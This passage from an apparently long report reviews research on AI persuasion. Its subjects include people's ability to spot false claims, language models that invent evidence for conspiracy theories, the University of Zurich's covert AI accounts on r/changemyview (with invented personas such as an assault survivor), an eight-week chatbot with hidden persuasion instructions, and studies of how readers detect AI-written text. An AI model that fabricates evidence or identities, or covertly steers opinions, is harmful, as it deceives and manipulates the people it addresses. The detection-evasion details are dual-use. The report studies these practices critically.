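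The rating is a coarse measure of whether people noticed false claims. A participant might have doubted one figure out of 37 without having reason to call the partner a liar. "Lied or made things up" also suggests dishonesty, whereas a wrong date might look like an ordinary mistake. Someone who enjoyed the conversation, or had just changed their mind because of it, might have been reluctant to give a harsh rating. Errors by the fact-checker would also weaken the correlation. The result is good evidence that inaccurate persuaders didn't get a bad reputation, but weaker evidence that people couldn't recognise false claims, because nobody asked them about any particular claim.

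### Judging one claim at a time

People perform much better when researchers ask about particular claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 749 American adults to rate how believable claims about recent news events were, from 1 to 7. Each person saw 13 false claims written by GPT-4o and 7 true ones that the researchers had compiled from news outlets and official sources. The claims were typically under 20 words, about the length of the sample comment's sentence on building permits.

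For a random pair of one true and one false claim, participants who had received no guidance ranked the true one as more believable 76% of the time. This is the same kind of measure as the 52% above, where 50% means pure guesswork. The gap between the two figures is large, but a true claim and a false one also differ more than two conversations that each contain a mixture.

Guo and colleagues also tried to improve people's judgement. Asking participants to consider accuracy had no clear effect. Others studied persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and were reminded that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. They scored 80%, but the study's main measure, the average gap between ratings of true and false claims, didn't widen significantly. For claims on unfamiliar topics, the gap did widen, by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale.

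The 76% may overstate people's ability to check facts. A machine wrote all the false claims and none of the true ones, so readers might partly have been reacting to differences in style. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) avoided this problem by including both true and false news fragments written by AI. Its 504 participants recognized 75.1% of the false fragments as false and 65.8% of the true ones as true. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and are all old now, so newer ones may be harder to catch.

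Participants in that study also got worse as they went on. They spotted 71.2% of the fakes among their first ten fragments, but only 60.9% among the 21st to 30th. Loth and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because the analysis didn't account for differences between the people who stopped early and those who continued. If tiredness did cause the decline, people would probably also read less carefully in a conversation with 37 claims.

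The most controlled comparison, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), had language models write a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one to each of 54 non-political questions. The 560 participants each rated nine answers, and on average they rated correct answers highest and badly wrong ones lowest. Showing them Google results made them more doubtful of the wrong answers. Having them run the search themselves did this too, and also made them trust the correct answers more. For a reader of the sample comment, looking up the permit statistics is therefore likely to be more useful than general suspicion, which can lead people to reject true claims as well.

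False claims seem only slightly harder to spot when a machine writes them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises a 2023 experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true or false. They scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. These high scores can't be applied to fact-dense comments, because a tweet that contradicts common knowledge is far easier to reject than an unfamiliar percentage.

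People are much worse at noticing false claims when they know little about the subject and the AI can argue back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser was either reliable, always arguing for the right answer, or unreliable, always arguing for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the team found no clear difference between the two.

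The questions were deliberately difficult, and in a preliminary test people got only 47% of them right with two options each. Participants therefore knew little that they could check a confident explanation against. Jones and colleagues found that advisers did better when arguing for the truth only if participants had already been very confident in their own answer. Most readers of the sample comment are in a similar position. They may know roughly whether rents have gone up, but few could say whether 31% overstates the fall in permits, and nobody tells them the right answer afterwards.

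### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

In these quizzes, a false answer was just a wrong option. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when its whole case is true. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that the information might be inaccurate.

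In three of the studies, the researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The latest study used four leading models from early 2026. The figures below show how far each moved people in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, and how many of its claims in favour of the theory were false:

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when told to argue for it |
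|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Neither accuracy nor falsehood gave the models a clear advantage in persuading people. A model could make mostly false claims and still move people by 16 to 21 points, but Claude made the smallest share of false claims and moved people the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

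The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for it, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. This shows that a developer can build a persuasive model that resists requests to argue for such theories, though someone with bad intentions can choose another model.

In an earlier study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds, to 4.55 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised people's belief in it, but by less than before.

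It did so mainly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, much as a correct permit figure in the sample comment could still mislead. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a comment would find nothing wrong. Readers who could spot false claims, the skill measured in the other experiments, would not be protected against it.

Two other results are more encouraging. When a second AI corrected the false claims immediately after the conversation, people typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The correction only helps people who read it, though, and the experiment required participants to do so. Participants also wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they talked with a model that argued against it. When the model argued for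 the theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seemed more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately believed.

The paper is less clear about whether people thought less of the AI that misled them. According to its abstract, they found that AI more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. But when the researchers pooled conversations from all four studies in which the model had followed its instructions, the AI that argued against conspiracy theories got better ratings.

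### After five to ten months

Most of the persuasion in the contest with the debaters didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the same positions again, about ten months later for most of them. Among these people, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was still detectable, at 1.5 points.

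Here, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation after a month in the 77,000-person experiment. The participants, issues and models differed, so the figures don't measure the same effect over time, but they suggest that the effect keeps fading after the first month. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

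The 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months helps answer the objection that participants might only have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since that kind of politeness should not last so long. It is slightly surprising that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, because its long, instant messages may have given people less chance to think critically, and opinions that change without much thought tend to fade sooner.

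One reply in a thread will probably have little influence on what readers think a year later. Someone who posts similar replies every week might have more influence, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### The case that dense argument informs

Hackenburg and colleagues see benefits as well as dangers in persuasion through facts. An argument full of information can teach people something, and a small charity or local campaign could use AI to compete with richer opponents. They also argue that AI persuasion should be compared with what people would otherwise have read. Much ordinary political campaigning is selective or misleading, and some of the AI models in their experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

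The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the claims being accurate and on people being able to absorb them. The researchers acknowledge that a rapid stream of facts could leave readers unable to tell which ones matter. The experiment measured whether participants felt they had learned a lot, so it can't show that they became better informed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones.

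## The covert AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part, unlike the paid volunteers in the persuasion experiments. The researchers used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a debate forum that banned undisclosed AI. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters give to comments that change their view.

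People post opinions on r/changemyview to have them challenged, and every direct reply must dispute at least part of the opinion. If a reply persuades the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards its writer a delta (∆). These deltas gave the researchers a public record of persuasion, which most comment threads lack.

### How the accounts produced their comments

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that they released without their names. Their software first skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

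- In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the *personalised* condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the *community-aligned* condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

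For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never less than 10. A researcher read each comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments from an archive the moderators later released, and found a median length of 226 words. The comments were much longer than the sample comment on rent caps.

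### What the deltas show

The abstract covers comments on 1,061 posts, of which the researchers kept 478 after dropping those that had since been deleted. It gives these results:

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
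| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

To compute the percentiles, the researchers calculated a success rate for each person who had written at least 30 comments in the forum during the previous year. A 99th percentile means that the AI's average rate was higher than those of about 99% of these people. The "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

The comparison between the three AI conditions is the stronger part of the evidence, because posts were randomly assigned to them. Tailoring replies to the poster's likely traits made no detectable difference. The experiment was too small to rule out an advantage of several points, but the result fits the 77,000-person experiment, where personalisation added less than half a point. Surprisingly, the community-aligned model did worst, although its developers had trained it on winning comments. It may have learned only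 the style of those comments and not what made them convincing.

The comparison with humans is much weaker, because nobody assigned posts at random to a person or a machine. People choose which posts to answer, and some write a single line or reply after the poster has already changed their mind. The AI accounts sent the best of 16 drafts, usually within the first half hour. According to the abstract, their lead remained after the researchers adjusted for response time, and it was similar across topics, but such adjustments can't remove differences that nobody measured. The ranking among experts, in which the generic AI came out ahead of 96% of them, is more informative than the 3% baseline, since experts presumably write few careless replies.

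Another problem is that the researchers left deleted posts out of the success rate. People who delete a post because they lost interest or disliked the replies probably haven't awarded a delta, so dropping these posts raises the rate. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the researchers also dropped them from the human baseline. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. If the 583 deleted posts had produced none, the rate over all 1,061 would be roughly 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline but well short of the "three to six times" that the researchers reported.

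A delta is also a loose measure of opinion change. The poster decides whether to award one, in public and in a forum that exists to reward changed minds. The abstract reproduces a thread between human users in which the poster argued for paying teachers more in subjects with shortages. The poster gave a delta to a reply about resentment between colleagues, with thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored, but may well have still supported higher pay. An experiment that asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 would have shown how far the poster moved, and a later survey could have shown whether the change lasted.

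Cory Alpert and David Adams of the University of Melbourne argue in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025) that some posters may themselves have been bots, in which case models were persuading other models. This probably happened occasionally, but it is unlikely to explain most of the deltas, because La Cava and colleagues found only small shares of AI text in most of the Reddit communities they measured.

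Other scientists can't settle these questions, because the researchers decided not to publish the full study and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The surviving evidence does support the modest conclusion that AI-written comments led a fair number of unpaid people, in a real forum, to concede publicly that they had reconsidered something. Even the crudest figure, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, is 7.7%. The evidence doesn't show how the same models would have compared with equally careful human writers.

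### Lives that nobody had lived

Some of the accounts posed as people who did not exist, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault. Another said it had worked as a surrogate mother, and used this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as a counsellor for abuse victims and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Willison quotes a comment about immigration whose supposed author had a Hispanic wife and described how her relatives voted and how they had entered the United States.

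Willison also quotes from a document with the planned prompts, which prohibited "lying about facts and real events" but allowed a model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Under these rules, a model writing the sample comment would have needed real sources for the fall in permits, the 2022 study and the minister's admission, but it could have made up the last sentence, "I managed 60 flats under the cap."

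That detail is fabricated if the writer never managed any flats. Most people on the site use pseudonyms, so a fact-checker couldn't find out whose employment records to ask for. The Zurich team's rule therefore prohibited only the lies that other users could have caught.

Invented experience was common in these comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive, and it found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Almost three quarters of all the comments referred to outside sources, such as laws or research reports, so many must have done both, much as the sample comment does. The labels don't show whether the sources existed or supported the point.

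Knowing that a machine wrote a claim usually tells a reader little about whether it is true, but claims of personal experience are also an exception. A model can report a correct permit figure, but it has no experience of managing a flat. The last sentence of the sample comment is false if a model invented the experience, but it may be true if a retired property manager asked a model to tidy up her English. To judge that sentence, a reader needs to know who wrote the comment and where the experience came from.

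It isn't clear how much the invented lives helped. Willison argues that they make the comparison with humans unfair, because people might also be more persuasive if they could invent a biography. The researchers didn't randomise the use of personas, and the archive doesn't show which condition produced which comment. In the 77,000-person experiment, telling a model to use stories worked no better than telling it to persuade. But those participants had been warned that they might be talking to an AI, and a story about surviving an assault is presumably more persuasive when readers believe that a survivor is telling it.

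### Who noticed

The forum's users are practised at picking arguments apart, yet according to the abstract, none of them ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, of which there were over 1,500. This is the researchers' own account, and some users may have had suspicions without voicing them. Somebody who suspected a comment could have scrolled past it, or might not have wanted to call a self-described rape victim a bot.

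The moderators didn't notice either. They learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended, and they told the forum's users on 26 April.

Reddit's own systems did better. Alpert and Adams report that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though they add that the order of events is somewhat unclear. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson stated that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment, which is consistent with Alpert and Adams's figure (62%). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company had not known about the research, but it could have recognised accounts as fake and removed them without knowing who ran them.

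Reddit has not explained what gave the accounts away. Its systems may have reacted to the text of the comments, to the accounts' behaviour, or to both. Behaviour includes an account's creation date, network address, posting regularity and coordination with other accounts. The spokesperson mentioned detecting "inauthentic accounts", which suggests behaviour but doesn't prove it. The 62% is therefore not a detection rate for AI-written text. Nor can we work out a false positive rate, because Reddit didn't report how many genuine users its systems removed in the same months.

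If behaviour was the trigger, the method has an advantage over text-based software when comments are too short for that software to judge, because an account's history grows with every post. Readers can use that history too. In the archive, the average account claimed a first-person identity in about 20 comments, so a reader who can't verify one life story can still check whether the same account told a different one a week earlier. Neither approach would help much against a person who occasionally posts an AI-written reply from an account they have used for years.

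Jaidka and Ahmed think the accounts' comments had a recognisable signature in their wording, with far more appeals to authority and far more disagreement than human comments in the forum. However, they took the human figures from earlier studies, not from the same threads. They found disagreement in 93.3% of the accounts' comments, but this is partly because the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the poster.

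### The objections and the defence

The main objection to the experiment was that none of the users had consented. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist and member of Switzerland's national commission for biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must be told about a study's risks even when they are low. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and objected to its use of false identities and its profiling of users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the profiling prompt included the false statement that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

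Another concern was harm to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes both Gilbert and the researchers, who admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The researchers wrote that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had chosen a place where people ask for arguments against their own views.

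Part of this defence is sound. Users who knew which comments came from a machine would have reacted differently, and a simulation can't show how real posters respond. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. That method is safer but answers a narrower question. But the defence doesn't explain why the models needed to pose as abuse survivors, or why the researchers approached the moderators only afterwards. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

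The University of Zurich's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators and to Alpert and Adams, the plan approved then involved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without asking for a new review.

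When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. After the moderators went public, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised to the forum's users and decided not to publish, a decision the university described as voluntary. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. A data protection official told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users might have broken the law.

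### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A later experiment tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to be studied. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants a version with hidden instructions for the next eight weeks. It was told to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one.

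The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. On a 0–100 scale, these effects would be about 1 point and 12 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The hidden argument shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

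This can be reconciled with the Zurich results, because the researchers hid different things in the two experiments. The voters knew that they were using an AI, but not that it was trying to influence them. On r/changemyview, people didn't know that the commenters were machines, though they did know that the commenters wanted to change their minds. Because that intent was open, the Zurich comments resemble the open conversation more than the hidden argument. The same is true of a rebuttal in a political thread, where everyone knows that the writer is trying to win.

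The hidden argument did so little partly because it seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity explains only part of the result. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people whom the argument actually reached. In standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), it is

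0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 on the same measure, about five times as large. The length of the argument may account for some of the difference, since the hidden version typically contained 54 words about basic income per conversation and the open one 212.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether repeated exposure makes an argument more persuasive. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect grew. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded by it. Even they encountered it fewer than two times on average, so the result can't rule out an effect from someone who posts a long rebuttal in the same forum every day.

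Participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more likely than those with the normal chatbot to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial reason for AI companies not to try covert persuasion. It would be a much weaker deterrent to someone with a few dozen throwaway accounts, who has no customers to lose.

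## Tests of whether readers can recognise AI-written arguments

Users of r/changemyview never publicly suspected that AI had written the Zurich team's comments, but nobody had asked them to look for it. Most people seem not to consider AI unless prompted. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive* describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Most didn't consider that AI might have written them, including those who used AI for their own writing. Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask their participants whether they had been talking to a machine, since the question could have affected later conversations.

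Participants in recognition tests are asked whether a text is AI-written, so the results probably overstate how often an ordinary reader would notice. The share of AI texts a reader recognises is also not enough to measure skill, because someone who calls every text AI will recognise 100% of the AI texts but be wrong about every human one. Measuring skill also requires the reader's false positive rate, which is how often they call human texts AI. If the two rates are equal, the reader is doing no better than guessing.

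### Live debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each was randomly assigned to debate either another participant or GPT-4. The debates lasted ten minutes and consisted of an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants then guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI.

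Participants who had debated GPT-4 correctly identified their opponent as AI about three times in four, but those who had debated a person were right only 52% of the time (95% interval 47.3 to 56.7), mistaking the other 48% of their opponents for AI. If half of the opponents had been AI, overall accuracy would have been about 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

GPT-4 may have been easier to spot here than in a comment thread. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences per stage, while the human debaters wrote more, so its brevity could have given it away. Its sentences were also harder to read.

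The experiment's main purpose was to measure persuasion. Some opponents, human or AI, received the participant's age, gender, politics and a few other details. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of raising a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them (95% interval 26% to 161%). Salvi and colleagues calculate that this made GPT-4 the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

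The paper originally concluded that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The personal details may still have some effect, but the 77,000-person experiment suggests that it is small.

Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who thought they had debated a person, so recognising an AI did not obviously protect them from being persuaded. Perhaps people find it easier to concede to a machine, or perhaps participants decided that such good arguments must have come from one.

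### Reddit threads side by side

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) used text much closer to online comments. They took real Reddit threads about everyday subjects such as food, health and relationships, and had a model rewrite every comment at about its original length. The 203 participants saw real and artificial threads side by side and tried to pick the human one. They were right in 61% of 1,205 choices, where guessing would give 50%.

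GPT-4o was easier to spot than Meta's Llama 3 70B, although it was the more expensive model. Readers chose correctly 66% of the time with GPT-4o and 56% with Llama. The researchers suggest that Llama's training text may have included more social media, and that GPT-4o had the polished style of a commercial assistant.

Readers of a real thread don't have a human-written version of each text to compare it with. If impressions of how human a text seems follow bell curves, 61% accuracy in a side-by-side test corresponds to about 58% when readers judge texts one at a time.

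Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer threads to be easier to judge because they contain more evidence. They showed participants between 1 and 16 comments and found no overall effect of length (p = 0.36). Participants did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but this was the only significant result among five such comparisons and may be luck. With 16 comments, their accuracy was close to chance again, possibly because they had stopped reading carefully.

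### Five people who were rarely wrong

A few readers are far better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles under 1,000 words were AI-written. Half of the 300 articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The paper's introduction gives the number of judgements as 1,790, but the paper also gives 1,740, which matches the total of the freelancers' assignments.

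Four of the freelancers never used AI for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were barely better than chance. They still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five often wrote or edited with AI. On the same 60 articles, they recognised 93% of the AI texts and mislabelled 3% of the human ones, with an average certainty of 4.39. A majority vote of these five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

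Five people can show that the skill exists, but not how common it is. The result also seems to conflict with a finding by Chein and colleagues, cited in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), that seeing more mixed human and AI content online didn't improve recognition. One likely explanation is that people who write with a chatbot know which words came from it and can learn its patterns, while people who scroll past AI comments don't find out which ones they were.

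Even the frequent users might do much worse with comments. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and there is a simple reason why articles should be easier. Suppose a model uses some favourite phrase once per 1,000 words on average, and people use it once per 10,000 (both rates are invented). If the phrase appears at random, the probability of finding it at least once in a text of *n* words is

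1 − e^(−*n* × rate)

A 1,000-word article has a 63% chance of containing the phrase if the model wrote it and a 10% chance if a person did, so finding the phrase is useful evidence. For a 50-word comment, the chances are about 5% and 0.5%. The phrase would be just as suspicious there, but about 95% of the model's comments wouldn't contain it. Articles also have invented quotations and tidy conclusions, which short comments mostly lack.

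However, extra text only helps readers who know what to look for. The four freelancers who didn't write with AI were close to chance even with whole articles, and a similar lack of skill may explain why longer threads didn't help in the Reddit test. Longer texts do contain evidence that a skilled reader could use. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that leading AI models can reliably tell human from AI prose in documents averaging 751 words.

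### Tests from 2026

Later experiments with ordinary readers have mostly given similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, which included 24 estimates of how well people recognise AI text. Only two were significantly above chance, but some of the studies had as few as two readers, so a non-significant result is often weak evidence that readers can't recognise AI text. In one of these two, a study with only 21 participants, those who knew beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't.

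Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 people couldn't distinguish AI news fragments from human ones. This is weak evidence, because about 98% of the fragments were AI-written and the models were already old. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000.

A more useful test is *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), which used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's small Gemma 3. Participants correctly identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the AI-altered ones. They recognised posts altered by Claude more often than those altered by Gemma (49% against 37%). Telling Claude not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to recognise, as participants identified 53% of them.

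Most of the difference between these figures and the much better three in four from the GPT-4 debates comes from how readily people suspected AI. The table leaves out "don't know" answers and gives the accuracy each group would have had if half of the texts were AI, so chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | Texts | Readers | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
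| Salvi and colleagues | Live debates | Paid volunteers | about 75% | 48% | about 64% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Pairs of Reddit threads | 203 paid volunteers | – | – | 61% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles | 4 who don't write with AI | 57% | 52% | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles | 5 who often do | 93% | 3% | 95% |
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* | LinkedIn posts | Survey participants | 50% | 25% | 63% |

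The debaters mistook about half of their human opponents for AI, while the LinkedIn readers mistook only a quarter of the human posts for AI text. The two groups were still almost equally good at telling AI from human text.

Political subjects may make AI-written arguments harder to recognise. Digital Today describes a timed game in which players had two minutes to find ten bot comments. They reached 76% accuracy when the comments were about data centres, but only 63% on immigration and 61% on women's rights, where they also accused more real people of being bots. Players may have been quicker to suspect commenters they disagreed with, though the game didn't test this.

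Being able to ask questions doesn't reliably help. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges talked with a person and a model, and their final verdict was right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16. Participants in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) did better in group discussions, with 72% accuracy, or about 70% after correcting for the unequal numbers of people and machines.

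None of these 2026 tests repeated the comparison between frequent and infrequent AI users, so we don't know whether the five freelancers would be as accurate at recognising text from the latest models.

### Which cues work

The freelancers who didn't write with AI relied on plausible but mostly wrong ideas. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought that people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who got no feedback on their answers did better if they already believed that AI writes grammatically.

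The frequent users looked for particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", and mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. Sentence patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things, came next at 36%. Some noticed that every expert quoted in an article sounded the same. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) records similar signs, including lists of three and mechanically consistent sentences, in real cases where people identified AI writing.

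Such signs can fail when the model changes. One of the five frequent users, a freelancer, took contractions and slang as evidence of a human writer. The freelancer recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's later o1-pro, which used more informal language. When o1-pro had instructions to avoid known signs of AI, the freelancer recognised none of its articles. Vocabulary can also lead readers to mistake human writing for AI writing, because some people use words such as "crucial" themselves.

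Politeness separates humans from models well, at least when nobody has told the model how to behave. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) had three older models reply to posts from r/changemyview. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Among human comments that had won deltas, trust was the second rarest of the nine social qualities measured. But a user can remove this cue by asking for a blunt reply.

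*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which readers wrongly took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. The belief has some basis, since the human debaters in the GPT-4 experiment used "I" more often than the model did. But a model can use "I" whenever its instructions call for it, as the Zurich accounts did when describing their invented lives.

Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) associated typos and emotional language with human commenters, and highly structured or overconfident writing with AI. These cues are also unreliable, because anyone can ask a model to include a few typos, and a careful human writer might well be structured and overconfident.

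### Do figures make a comment look human?

None of these experiments changed only the number of figures in a text and then asked readers who wrote it. The indirect evidence is mixed, and the kind of detail probably matters more than the amount.

Incidental detail tends to look human. *READER* (2026) includes instructions for AI-text detection that list small numbers, place names and time markers as signs of a human writer, provided they don't feel like filler. *AGENT-X* (2025) similarly describes specific details in human writing as quirky and those in AI writing as predictable. Both sets of guidelines are for software, so they don't show how readers react.

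A reply made up only of evidence may look mechanical. Some of the best performers in the Reddit test said they had recognised AI threads because the writing was purely factual or explained too much. In the debates, GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while people told more stories. Participants also tended to think that easy-to-read text came from human opponents, and a list of statistics is seldom easy to read.

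Readers may give facts little weight as evidence for or against machine authorship. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that style and social or emotional impressions mattered more to whether a system passed as human than traditional ideas of intelligence. In five-minute chats, their participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Russell and colleagues left factual accuracy out of their analysis because it didn't seem to be an important cue for the freelancers.

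### Different models, the same argument

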